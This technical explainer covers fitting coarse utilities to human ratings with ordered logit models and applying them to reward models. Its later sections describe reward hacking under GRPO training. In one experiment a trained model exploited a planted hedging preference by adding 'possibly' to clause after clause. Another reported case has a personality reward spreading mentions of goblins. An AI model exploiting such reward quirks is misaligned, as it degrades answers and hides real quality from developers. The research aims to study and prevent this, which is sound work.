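2. Ask some of the same people again after a few days. Stable but opposite choices indicate disagreement, which calls for separate utilities. Changing choices suggest guessing.
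3. Show a new group of raters exactly how the options differ, and give them time to consider it. If most of them now choose the same option, the original raters missed a difference.
4. Improve one option by a noticeable amount. If people still have no preference, the options may be incomparable, or the thresholds may lie on differences instead of on value.

Pointing out the differences in every pair to raters is too expensive, but doing so for a sample can show how far to trust the other judgments. Suppose a researcher inserts a known error into some answers. Raters choose the correct answer 60% of the time in ordinary conditions and 90% of the time when someone points out the error. The log-odds are about 0.41 and 2.2, so the preference measured in ordinary conditions is only about 18% as strong as the one measured when raters know about the error.

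Suppose 400 ordinary answers split evenly on a different pair. The 95% margin of error on the log-odds is about 4/√400 = 0.2. If raters paid full attention, the difference in value would be at most about 0.2, small enough to treat as a tie for many purposes. If the multiplier is 0.18, the difference could be as large as 1.1, and about 75% of informed raters might prefer the same option. Reducing that limit to 0.2 would take about 12,000 ordinary answers, or 400 from informed raters.

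This calculation assumes that any real difference is about as hard to notice as the inserted error, and that informed raters judge for themselves instead of deferring to the hint. Researchers should therefore insert several kinds of error and use the lowest plausible multiplier for the pair. If the resulting limit is still too wide, the learner should record the difference as unknown and not require the model to give both options the same level.

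## Fitting a coarse utility to ratings

To fit a coarse utility, a learner has to estimate both the utilities of the options and the thresholds that separate one rating from the next, using the same ratings. This is usually done with an ordered logit, a statistical model that turns a continuous score into probabilities of ordered answers. It extends the Bradley-Terry model to comparisons that allow ties or degrees of preference, and to star ratings.

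### Deriving the ordered logit

Suppose a reader's impression of a novel varies from day to day. Let u be the novel's utility to the reader, and let the impression on a given day be u + ε, where ε is random noise with a logistic distribution. The probability that ε is at most z is then

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

On a five-star scale, the reader has four thresholds, t₁ < t₂ < t₃ < t₄, and gives at most k stars when the impression is at most t_k. This happens when ε is at most t_k − u, so

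P(at most k stars) = σ(t_k − u)

The probability of exactly k stars is the difference between two of these:

P(k stars) = σ(t_k − u) − σ(t_(k−1) − u)

For one star the second term is 0, and for five stars the first term is 1. With thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3, a novel with a utility of 2 has a 1% chance of getting one star, 4% of two, 22% of three, 46% of four and 27% of five.

The learner fits the utilities and thresholds to the ratings the same way it would fit the utilities of a Bradley-Terry model. It then drops the noise to get the coarse utility. This novel's utility lies between the thresholds at 1 and 3, so the novel belongs in the fourth cell.

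When a person compares A with B, the difference s = u(A) − u(B) replaces u, and the thresholds apply to this difference. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that the logistic curve follows from assuming that the noise in the impression of each option has a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed. Normally distributed noise gives a similar model called the probit. The table shows the probabilities that a person judges A to be worse than, tied with or better than B when s is 0.5.

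| Thresholds | Worse | Tie | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| −0.3 and 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Both at 0 (Bradley-Terry) | 0.38 | 0 | 0.62 |

In the first row, the probability of "worse" is σ(−1 − 0.5) = 0.18, and the probability of "worse" or "tie" is σ(1 − 0.5) = 0.62. The probability of a tie is therefore 0.62 − 0.18 = 0.44, and the probability of "better" is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38.

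The difference in utility is the same in every row, but shortcuts for handling ties would give estimates that vary between rows. Dropping the ties and fitting a Bradley-Terry model would give 0.73 for the first row and 0.57 for the second. Counting each tie as half a vote for each option would give 0.40 and 0.49. The ordered logit gives 0.5 for both rows if its thresholds are right.

### What ratings cannot determine

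The formula contains utilities and thresholds only in the form t_k − u. If we add the same number c to every utility and every threshold, then

(t_k + c) − (u + c) = t_k − u

so every probability stays the same, and no amount of data can reveal c. The learner has to fix it by convention, for example by setting one threshold to zero. This does no harm if only the order of the options matters. In comparisons, adding c to every utility cancels out of the differences, so the thresholds stay where they are.

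The unit of the scale is also a convention. Doubling a person's noise changes the formula to σ((t_k − u)/2), which is the same as halving all the utilities and thresholds. A noisy or inattentive rater therefore looks like someone for whom the options differ little in utility.

Even less can be learned from ratings without noise. Villemaud and colleagues point out that applying any increasing function to all the scores and thresholds leaves noiseless ratings unchanged, so they give information about order but not spacing.

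A more serious ambiguity arises when each user has their own thresholds. Suppose item j has a shared value v_j, and user i's utility for it is v_j + a_i, where a_i measures how much the user likes everything. Suppose also that the user's thresholds are t_k + b_i, where b_i measures severity. Each rating then depends on

(t_k + b_i) − (v_j + a_i) = t_k − v_j + (b_i − a_i)

The ratings depend on a_i and b_i only through the difference b_i − a_i. A user who dislikes everything (a = −1, b = 0) therefore gives exactly the same ratings as one who is severe (a = 0, b = 1). Collecting more ratings from a user doesn't help distinguish the two cases, because every rating depends on the same difference.

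*A Sequential Decision Approach to Ordinal Preferences in Recommender Systems* (Tran, Phung and Venkatesh, 2012) fixes the lowest threshold at −2.5 for every user of a five-point scale to prevent arbitrary shifts. This convention makes a harsh rater appear to get little value from anything.

A recommender can choose which novel to suggest to a given user without resolving the ambiguity, but the ambiguity does affect whether that user would be better off doing something other than reading, and how to average their utility with other people's. Resolving it takes evidence from outside the ratings, such as the user's choice between reading a novel and receiving $5. That choice doesn't depend on the rating thresholds, though the learner still needs to know what $5 is worth to the user.

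### Assumptions about the raters

The ordered logit assumes that all ratings reflect one underlying scale. Suppose half the viewers of a film give it one star and half give it five. With thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3, the best-fitting utility is 0. The model then predicts that 46% of viewers give three stars, although none did, and that only 5% give one star and 5% give five.

Tran and colleagues argue that a single scale suits answers such as income ranges better than ratings that mix several standards. In their alternative model, the user starts at the lowest rating and asks whether the item deserves more, then repeats the question at each level with a fresh impression and a new threshold, so the standards can differ between levels. In one of their tests, this model predicted held-out ratings about as well as the ordered logit. The typical probability it gave to the actual rating was 29.6%,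 compared with 29.0% for the ordered logit.

Thresholds also have to stay fixed, or shifts that come with experience will look like changes in the items' value. A learner can detect a shift if the user rates some old items again, although a change of taste that affected every item equally would look the same as a shift in thresholds.

The assumed shape of the noise mainly affects the spacing of utilities. An item that exceeds a threshold in 99.9% of ratings is 6.9 units above it if the noise is logistic, but only 5.6 units above it if the noise is normal with the same standard deviation. The order of the items is less sensitive to this assumption when the same people rate every item, because a higher utility makes a high rating more likely under either shape.

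A poor choice of noise can also cancel the benefit of an ordinal model. In the same test by Tran and colleagues, a model that treated ratings as ordinary numbers had a root-mean-square error of 0.932 points on a five-point scale. The ordinal model had an error of 0.911 with logistic noise (the ordered logit), 0.928 with normal noise and 0.937 with Gumbel noise. With Gumbel noise, it was therefore less accurate than the model that treated ratings as ordinary numbers.

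### Assumptions about which ratings exist

If only one user rates each item, the learner cannot distinguish a good item from a lenient user. Several users must rate each item, and their ratings must also link the items. Suppose one group of readers rates only crime novels and another rates only romances. The learner could add 10 to the utility of every crime novel and to every threshold of the crime readers without changing the probability of any rating. It therefore could not determine from the ratings whether the crime novels or the romances are better, however many readers there were. A few readers who rate both would connect the two scales.

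The data must also include ratings on both sides of each threshold. If a user has never given one star, lowering their first threshold always makes their ratings more probable, so the best-fitting estimate is minus infinity. Suppose the user gave at least two stars to each of ten equally good items. The probability of this is 62% if the first threshold is 3 below the items' utility, 94% if it is 5 below and nearly 100% if it is 10 below. The ratings are therefore fairly good evidence that the threshold is low but hardly any evidence of how low.

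Finally, whether a rating is missing should not depend on how much the person values the item. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, note that developers often estimate recommender models from datasets missing a very high proportion of the possible ratings. The gaps are harmless if they are random, but people may watch only films they expect to like, or review a product only when it breaks.

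A short calculation shows how much harm this can do. Suppose users give a thumbs up or thumbs down, and those who like an item are r times as likely to rate it as those who don't. Then

observed odds of a thumbs up = true odds × r

so the log-odds shift by log r. If r is the same for every item, the shift acts like a change in the threshold and leaves the order intact. If r varies, the order can change. Suppose half the viewers like a film, and they are four times as likely to rate it as the others. It then gets a thumbs up in 80% of ratings. Suppose 80% of buyers like a stapler, but the disappointed ones are four times as likely to rate it. It gets a thumbs up in only 50%.

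We can't determine r from the ratings alone. One remedy is to ask a sample of users to rate randomly chosen items, then estimate how the voluntary ratings differ from these.

### Learning thresholds together with a reward model

Developers of AI systems have usually handled graded comparisons with rules of thumb, such as giving "much better" three times the weight of "slightly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the ordered logit to the difference between a reward model's scores for two chatbot responses, and learns the thresholds and the reward model together. The data come from the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets, in which people compared responses on a seven-level scale from −3 (significantly worse) to 3 (significantly better), so the model needs six thresholds.

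"Modelling Human Preferences as Coarse Utilities" proves that this method needs regularisation, a penalty that keeps parameters from growing too large. Suppose the reward model places every training comparison between the correct thresholds. Multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number greater than one then makes every correct answer more probable. For example, a tie with a score difference of 0.5 and thresholds at −1 and 1 has a probability of 44%. If we multiply everything by ten, the probability rises to 99%. A larger multiplier always improves the fit, so no finite solution is best.

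Comparisons on the wrong side of a threshold would stop this growth, because the loss from them rises in proportion to the multiplier. However, a large neural network may be able to memorise nearly every training comparison.

Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds. Without it, the thresholds and scores kept growing throughout training. A moderate penalty made them settle, although the thresholds sometimes jumped from one stable arrangement to another, and the researchers excluded model versions saved during these jumps. The penalty also pulls the thresholds towards zero, so a learned threshold is not an exact measure of a just noticeable difference.

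Their second theorem gives a reason to make the thresholds symmetric. Suppose that swapping the two responses only reverses the answer. "A is better" at a difference of s must then be as likely as "A is worse" at −s. For a scale with one level on each side of a tie, this means

σ(s − t₁) = σ(t₋₁ + s)

for every s, which requires t₋₁ = −t₁. The same argument applies to the other levels and reduces the six thresholds to three.

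Asymmetric thresholds can account for a bias toward the response shown first or second. Thresholds at −0.5 and 1.5 give the same probabilities as thresholds at −1 and 1 with 0.5 subtracted from every difference, as if people were biased against the response they saw first. If the order is random and the aim is to ignore such a bias, it is reasonable to assume that the thresholds are symmetric.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested their method with three language models, two training datasets and two benchmarks of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The symmetric version beat the asymmetric one in 10 of the 12 combinations and had the highest average of all six methods in 7. One of the older rules of thumb came first in four of the other five. The researchers used a single random seed, so small differences may be due to chance.

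On one of these benchmarks, RewardBench, the symmetric model made 282 errors, compared with 433 for a plain Bradley-Terry model. Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the average size of its errors, meaning how much higher it scored the worse response, was 87% smaller. This second figure is hard to interpret because the penalty keeps the symmetric model's scores small and the unit of the scale is arbitrary. A margin of 0.5 in one model may mean as much as a larger margin in the other. Dividing each margin by the typical spread of that model's scores would make the comparison fairer.

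### Why the reported accuracies differ

The researchers also tested whether the symmetric model could predict which of the seven levels a person chose. The table shows the results for models based on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Data | Exactly right | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, training (8,677 comparisons) | 60.2% | 95.7% |
| HelpSteer2, test (448 comparisons) | 29.7% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer3, validation | about 55% | about 85% |

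The test accuracy is far below the validation accuracy mainly because the two figures come from different datasets and training runs. Within HelpSteer2, exact accuracy fell by half between the training and test comparisons, which suggests that the model had memorised many of its training answers. The standard error of the test figure is about 2 percentage points, too small to explain a gap of 25 points. Afsharrad and colleagues did not test how much of the gap comes from the labels, the amount of data or the length of training.

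Guessing a level at random would be exactly right 14% of the time and within one level at most 43% of the time. The model therefore learned something about strength of preference on HelpSteer2, but it would often assign a new comparison to the wrong level. Fitting thresholds to the scores of an already trained reward model did worse, with at most 16.1% exactly right.

The model assumes that all annotators share the same thresholds, which may account for some of the errors. Suppose half the annotators have thresholds at −1 and 1, the other half have them at −0.3 and 0.3, and the true difference is 0.5. If both groups judge the same pair, their pooled answers imply thresholds of about −0.63 and 0.63 and a difference of 0.49, which is close to the true difference. But if the groups judge different pairs and the learner applies these shared thresholds to both, it estimates the same difference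 of 0.5 as 0.39 in the first group's pairs and 0.61 in the second's.

An experiment with corrupted labels doesn't settle how much this matters. Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved labels up or down by one level, which they describe as a model of annotators with miscalibrated thresholds. Even with every label moved, the average RewardBench score was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. But random moves in both directions largely cancel out, while an annotator who always exaggerates small differences would shift all their labels in the same direction.

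### Treating graded labels as crowd averages

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, avoid thresholds by giving each label a number. On a five-level scale, "worse" might count as 0, "slightly worse" as 0.25, "same" as 0.5, "slightly better" as 0.75 and "better" as 1. They then fit the Bradley-Terry curve to these numbers, treating each as a fraction of a vote.

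This works if, for each pair, the average label equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. Then labels on a finer scale have the same average as yes-or-no labels but vary less. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response. Yes-or-no labels are 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, with a variance of 0.16. Labels with a tie option could be 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in 40%, which keeps the average at 0.8 but lowers the variance to 0.06.

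The assumption is strong because it equates how much people prefer a response with how many people prefer it. If everybody finds A slightly better, the average label is 0.75. The fitted difference is log(0.75/0.25) = 1.1, the same as if three quarters of people found A much better and one quarter found B much better.

Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. This makes the numbers meaningful, but it asks annotators to predict other people's views rather than report their own. In support, Liu and colleagues cite Galton's report of a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. But averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares, such as when every rater overlooks the same flaw.

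Their experiments show the benefit of finer labels when the assumption holds. They generated labels from the scores of an existing reward model, so that the average label was right by construction, and trained two small language models on them. On RewardBench, whose pairs came from outside the training data, the Llama model's accuracy was 76.7% with two label levels, 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. The Gemma model's accuracy was 82.4% with two levels and 85.8% with three or five. Human labels might not satisfy the assumption, and these experiments did not test whether they do.

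In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues held the number of training comparisons constant and varied the share of ties. Replacing a quarter of the comparisons with ties had little effect on accuracy but reduced one measure of error in the Gemma model's predicted probabilities from 6.48 to 0.60. The error probably fell because ties keep the scores from growing without limit. When every training comparison was a tie, the models learned nothing useful, since giving every response the same score fits such data perfectly.

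Liu and colleagues also object to an older formula for ties, the Rao-Kupper model, in which

P(A better) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + λ e^u(B)), with λ at least 1

Dividing the top and bottom of the Rao-Kupper probability by e^u(A) gives σ(s − log λ), so the model is an ordered logit with thresholds at −log λ and log λ. They argue that λ is an extra setting to tune, that longer scales would need more of them, and that a reward model doesn't have to predict ties. The first two objections are much weaker when the learner estimates the thresholds from the data. The third doesn't apply to a coarse utility, whose purpose is to represent which options are equally good.

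Afsharrad and colleagues provide a partial test on human labels. One of their rules of thumb assigns each graded label a fixed, hand-chosen probability, similar to the values Liu and colleagues use. The symmetric ordered logit had a higher average than this rule in 11 of the 12 combinations, although different hand-chosen values might have narrowed the gap.

### Giving each user separate thresholds

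Models with individual thresholds predate these reward models. Koren and Sill (2011), in *OrdRec*, built a recommender system that treats ratings as ordered categories and gives each user their own internal scale. As Tran and colleagues write the model, the probability that user i gives item j at most k stars is σ(t_ik − u_ij), where the thresholds t_ik and the utility u_ij both depend on the user. Because the system predicts the probability of every rating instead of a single number, it can distinguish an item that will almost certainly get three stars from one that could get anything from one to five. Koren and Sill tested it on Netflix and Yahoo! Music ratings.

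Survey researchers face the same problem, because some respondents use only the middle of a scale and others use mainly one end. Rossi, Gilula and Allenby (2001), in *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity*, deal with this by giving each respondent two parameters, a shift and a stretch, rather than a separate value for every threshold. RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistical language R, gives the formula for a later software version:

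impression of question j = μ_j + τ_i + σ_i × z_ij

Here μ_j is the average for the question, τ_i is the respondent's shift, σ_i is their stretch (not the logistic function) and z_ij is a normally distributed deviation. Everyone has the same thresholds, but shifting and stretching a respondent's impressions has the same effect as moving their thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are at −3, −1, 1 and 3, the average and shift are 0, and z has a standard deviation of 2. A respondent with a stretch of 1 gives one of the two extreme ratings 13% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a stretch of ½ and 45% for a stretch of 2.

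Ignoring these habits can create false correlations. Suppose respondents' answers to two questions are unrelated and each has a variance of 2. If differences in severity add a shared variance of 1 to both, the answers will have a correlation of 1/3. When Rossi and colleagues applied their model to a customer satisfaction survey, the correlations changed substantially, and the adjusted ratings were more closely related to what customers bought. Purchases are useful evidence here because they don't depend on how anyone uses the rating scale.

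The adjustment cannot fully separate severity from dislike. A customer who is unhappy with everything gives much the same answers as a severe one, so how the model separates them depends heavily on the distributions it assumes. If it attributes too much to severity, it will understate real dissatisfaction. Tran and colleagues' convention risks the opposite error of treating severity as dissatisfaction.

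The documentation also warns against using the software when a survey has only a few questions. Modellers usually build in the assumption that users are somewhat alike through a common prior, which treats users' parameters as draws from one distribution and pulls uncertain estimates towards that distribution's average.

The strength of this pull is easy to calculate in a simple case. A thumbs up or thumbs down on an item near a user's threshold carries about as much information about the threshold as a measurement with an error variance of 4. If severity varies between users with a variance of 1, the best estimate gives the user's own ratings a weight of about

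n / (n + 4)

after n ratings, and gives the rest to the population average. Suppose a user's ratings alone suggest that their threshold is 2 above average. With four ratings, the estimate is 1 above average. With 36, it is 1.8 above.

A common prior can give misleading estimates when users form distinct groups. If half of them have thresholds 2 below the average and half have thresholds 2 above it, a user with few ratings gets an estimate near the average, even though no user's thresholds are there.

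The available tests make it hard to tell how much individual thresholds contribute. The ordered logit that Tran and colleagues tested lets both the thresholds and the amount of noise vary by user and item, so its advantage over treating ratings as numbers can't be credited to the thresholds alone. Tran and colleagues also kept only users with at least 30 ratings, so they didn't test the harder case of users with few ratings.

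### When rating scales can take any form

Shifts and stretches may be too simple to describe how people use a scale. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes John Langford, programme chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, who found that normalising reviewers' scores was generally "significantly harmful". The small number of papers per reviewer could also explain this result. Suppose reviewers' severity has a variance of 0.5, while the scores that one reviewer gives to different papers have a variance of 4. Subtracting the reviewer's average on five other papers from a score removes the 0.5 but adds 4/5 = 0.8, because those papers may happen to be good or bad. A common prior on reviewers' severity would reduce the correction.

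Wang and Shah make no assumption about the scale except that each reviewer gives better papers higher scores. In their simplest case, two reviewers score one paper each, and chance decides who gets which. They prove that no fixed rule, such as choosing the paper with the higher score, can beat guessing in every case, but that a randomised rule can. Their rule chooses the higher-scoring paper with probability

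½ × (1 + w(d))

where d is the gap between the scores and w is an increasing function, such as d/(1 + d).

For example, suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better paper 0.9 and the worse one 0.8, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.2. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, it leads by 0.7. If the strict reviewer gets it, it trails by 0.5. The rule trusts the larger gap more, so it is right

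½ + ¼ × (0.7/1.7 − 0.5/1.5) = 52%

of the time. The better paper's two leads, counting a deficit as negative, always add up to a positive number, because each reviewer scores the better paper higher. If the higher-scoring paper is right under one assignment and wrong under the other, the gap is therefore larger when it is right.

This advantage over guessing is small, and it disappears when both papers fall in the same cell of a coarse scale. If the lenient reviewer would give both papers five stars and the strict one would give both three, the gap is two stars whichever paper each reviewer gets, so the rule is right exactly half the time.

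## Training an AI system on a coarse utility

Most reward models give continuous scores, so two answers that people consider equally good almost never receive the same score. A system trained on these scores learns to produce whichever answer scores higher.

### How training exploits ties

A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), can turn a tiny difference in score into a strong signal. The system writes several answers to one prompt, and the reward model scores them. In the formula given by *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), each answer then receives an advantage of

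(its score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

The algorithm makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose four answers score 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99. Their advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, the same as for scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1. A variant called Dr.GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the first set of scores has a hundredth of the effect of the second.

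A reward model tends to repeat its scoring errors on similar answers, so these errors matter more than ones that average out over training. If it scores answers with bullet points slightly too high, it pushes the system towards bullet points on every prompt.

Replacing an answer with an equally good one does no harm in itself, but taking a change too far does. Adding one "perhaps" may leave an answer as good as before, though adding one to every clause makes it worse. The system also loses variety if it always gives the same answer when many are good.

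Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use the known solution for the best possible result of such training:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(score/β)

Suppose two equally good answers start out equally likely, but their scores differ by 0.1. The higher-scoring answer becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other if β is 0.05, and about 22,000 times as likely if β is 0.01. If their scores were equal, they would stay equally likely, so a reward that is constant within each cell preserves the starting model's variety there.

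Zhang and colleagues argue that human raters favour familiar, predictable text, and that this preference decides between equally good answers in training. They model the score as the answer's true utility plus α times the logarithm of its starting probability. Substituting this into the formula raises the starting probability to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose three equally good jokes have starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α equals β, training changes these to 66%, 24% and 11%. If α is four times β, the first joke's probability rises to 92%.

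To test for this preference, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct, and estimated α from the raters' separate scores for helpfulness. The estimate was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which language model they used to measure how typical the text was. Equally correct answers may still differ in clarity, so part of this effect could be a preference that developers would want to keep.

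OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality in ChatGPT also encouraged mentions of goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to favour answers that mentioned these creatures over other answers to the same problem. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The habit also spread to answers without the nerdy personality, probably in part because model-written answers were reused as training data.

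One goblin in one answer is harmless, so a person judging single answers might reasonably rate the answer the same with or without it. The problem appears only across many answers, so ratings of single answers cannot reveal it. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data. OpenAI reports how often the reward favoured goblins but not by how much, so it is unclear whether coarser scores would have prevented the problem.

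*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides broader evidence that reward models handle near-ties badly. It compares the scores of six reward models with human ratings of 750 answers to open-ended prompts, averaging 25 ratings per answer. The scores correlated less strongly with the human ratings among answers of similar quality. Some of this drop is inevitable, because a given amount of error lowers a correlation more when the answers differ less. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes the paper's separate claims about how similar language models' outputs are, but does not cover the ratings.

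### Measuring ties and differences separately

A method called reward clustering replaces continuous scores with a few levels during training. Its developers assume that the answers to each prompt fall into finitely many levels of utility, which are the same for all users. These levels form a population-level partition with separate cells for each prompt.

Two quantities measure a reward model's quality. The tolerance ε is the largest difference in score that still counts as a tie.

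- Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two unequal answers scores higher by more than ε.
- Specificity is the probability that the scores of two equally good answers differ by less than ε.

If the tolerance is zero, a continuous reward model has a specificity of zero, even though it can have perfect discriminative ability, because it almost never gives two options exactly the same reward.

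A simple case shows how the two conflict. Suppose answers are either wrong (utility 0) or right (utility 1), and each score is the utility plus an independent error that is uniform between −½ and ½. Wrong answers then score between −½ and ½, and right ones between ½ and 1½, so a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one. The difference z between two errors lies between −1 and 1, with density 1 − |z|.

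Two equally good answers score within ε of each other when z lies between −ε and ε, so

specificity = 1 − (1 − ε)² = 2ε − ε²

A right answer leads a wrong one by 1 + z. This exceeds ε unless z is below −(1 − ε), which has probability ε²/2, so

discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

With a tolerance ε of 0.1, discriminative ability is 99.5% but specificity is only 19%. The average of the two is ½ + ε − ¾ε², which peaks at 5/6 when ε is 2/3, because a wider tolerance treats more real differences as ties. A single threshold at ½ puts every wrong answer in one cell and every right answer in the other, so both measures reach 100%.

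A slightly wrong threshold can still beat the continuous scores. If the threshold is too high or too low by a fraction d of the gap between the two levels, it puts a share d of one type of answer in the wrong cell. Discriminative ability then falls to 1 − d, and specificity falls to 1 − d(1 − d) if half of the tied pairs are right answers and half are wrong ones. The average of the two stays above the continuous scores' 5/6 as long as d is less than about 0.18.

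These results assume that errors never exceed half the gap between right and wrong answers. The developers also analyse normally distributed errors, for which no threshold is perfect. The table shows the results of their formulas with a tolerance of 0.1 for two gap sizes, measured in standard deviations of the error.

| Gap | Reward | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
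| 3 | Continuous | 97% | 17% | 57% |
| 3 | One threshold | 87% | 88% | 87% |
| 1 | Continuous | 74% | 6% | 40% |
| 1 | One threshold | 48% | 57% | 53% |

They prove that the threshold has the higher average for every gap and every tolerance from 0 up to 1, but the gain is sometimes only about one percentage point. With a noisy reward model, the threshold still misses more than half of the real differences.

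The average also gives the two quantities equal weight, which may not suit the data. Overall accuracy is

discriminative ability × share of unequal pairs + specificity × share of tied pairs

In the first case in the table, the threshold lowers discriminative ability by 10 points and raises specificity by 71, so it improves accuracy only if at least one pair in eight is a tie.

### Reward clustering step by step

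In practice, nobody knows where the ideal thresholds are. Reward clustering estimates which scores belong together from the reward model itself, without retraining it.

1. Score each answer in a group. Run the reward model on it four times with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the model's internal units, and use the spread of the results as the standard deviation σ of the score's error.
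2. For each pair of answers, calculate the probability that their true scores differ by less than a chosen amount Δ, assuming independent normal errors.
3. Merge answers into clusters, starting with the most similar, but only while every pair in a cluster has a probability above a chosen limit p*.
4. Rank the clusters by their average score and give each answer its cluster's rank as its reward.

The probability in step 2 is

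Φ((Δ − m)/s) − Φ((−Δ − m)/s)

where m is the difference between the two scores, s is √(σ₁² + σ₂²) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

For example, suppose answers A, B, C and D score 4.0, 3.6, 3.1 and 1.0, each with a σ of 0.3, and we choose a Δ of 1 and a p* of 80%. The probability is 92% for A and B, 88% for B and C, 59% for A and C, and below 1% for any pair that includes D. A and B merge first. C cannot join them because its probability with A is below 80%. The clusters are therefore AB, C and D, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

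B and C are close enough to share a cluster but are put in different ones. Closeness is defined by a threshold on differences, so it is not transitive, like the just noticeable differences in Luce's semiorders. Clustering still has to put each answer in exactly one cluster, so whether two answers share a cluster can depend on which other answers are in the group. If A had not been in the group, B and C would have received the same reward.

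The ranks also discard the size of the gaps. C scores 0.5 below B and 2.1 above D, but both gaps become one level. With GRPO, the continuous scores give the four answers advantages of 0.93, 0.58, 0.15 and −1.66. The clustered rewards give 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. Training would therefore treat A and B alike, as intended, but would discourage C instead of slightly encouraging it.

When the reward model is more uncertain, the formula can give different rewards to two answers with identical scores. If σ is 0.3, the probability that the answers are within 1 of each other is 98%, and they merge. If σ is 1, the probability falls to 52%, and they receive different rewards. A large Δ makes such differences less likely.

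More fundamentally, the clusters come from the reward model's scores, and the procedure doesn't check whether people find the answers in a cluster equally good. Whether they do depends on the choice of Δ and p*. The developers chose these values using 13 handwritten prompts, whose answers they had sorted into groups of equally good ones. They used a Δ of 10 for two reward models, 5 for a third and 0.08 for a fourth, because the models' scores are on different scales.

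### Results on a benchmark of ties

The developers first tested the method on the "Ties" part of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Each prompt in this part has one or more acceptable answers and at least three unacceptable ones. The developers treated all acceptable answers to a prompt as equally good and all unacceptable ones as equally bad, with a tolerance of 10% of the spread of scores for the prompt. The last column of the table, calculated from the other figures, shows the share of tied pairs above which clustering would raise overall accuracy.

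| Reward model | Discriminative ability, before and after | Specificity, before and after | Ties needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 15% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 29% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 28% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 28% |

Before clustering, all four models gave clearly different scores to more than half of the tied pairs. Clustering raised the average of the two quantities for every model, but the two Skywork models still separated about half of the tied pairs. GRM improved most on ties and also lost the most discriminative ability.

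Simpler methods did worse. Splitting each group at its median score raised specificity to about 60% but cut discriminative ability to about 67%. Averaging four dropout scores did not help, so the benefit comes from the clustering, not the repeated passes.

Clustering lowered all four models' combined scores on the benchmark. GRM fell from 67.7 to 45.1, for example, and Skywork V1 from 80.2 to 69.8. Most of that score depends on whether every acceptable answer beats every unacceptable one, so a model fails the whole prompt if clustering puts even one acceptable answer with an unacceptable one. The developers object that the benchmark allows large differences between equally good answers if the gap to the bad ones is larger, even though those differences affect training. Their own measure also has a weakness, because it lowers a reward model's specificity for ranking a near miss above nonsense,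 when unacceptable answers are rarely all equally bad.

The developers also varied the number of dropout passes from 3 to 12 for Skywork V1, with almost no effect. Specificity stayed at about 43%, barely above the 42.4% without clustering. The main test reached 52.5% with four passes, which is within that range, so another setting probably differed between the tests, and the benefit of clustering may depend heavily on it.

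### A planted preference for hedging

The next experiment tested whether clustering stops a system from exploiting a minor preference. The developers trained reward models on pairs of answers to prompts with precise instructions. In 80% or 90% of the pairs, only one answer followed the instructions. In the rest, both answers were equally correct, but one used hedging words such as "possibly", and the labels favoured the hedged answer. The developers then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, three times with each reward model.

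With continuous scores, the system first got better at following instructions, then got worse as training continued. This happened even when only 10% of the pairs concerned hedging. With 20%, the system hedged excessively. It answered a riddle with "a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar" early in training, and later added "possibly" to clause after clause. With clustered rewards, it hedged less and maintained its performance at following instructions.

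Clipping extreme scores, a common safeguard, worked well when 10% of the pairs concerned hedging but failed badly when 20% did. Clipping leaves small differences between mid-range scores unchanged.

This is the clearest evidence that training exploits differences between equally good answers, because the developers knew which answers were equally correct. But they also decided that the preference for hedging was spurious. It appeared in the labels just as a real preference would, so the clustering algorithm cannot distinguish the two. If the minor preference had been for a kinder tone, clustering would probably have weakened that too.

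### Training with four existing reward models

The largest experiment used the four reward models from the benchmark. The developers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 30,000 prompts about mathematics or precise instructions and 30,000 from real chatbot conversations. They used GRPO with eight answers per prompt, two strengths of the penalty β and three runs per setting. They then tested the trained models on two mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K and MATH) and one instruction-following benchmark (IFEval).

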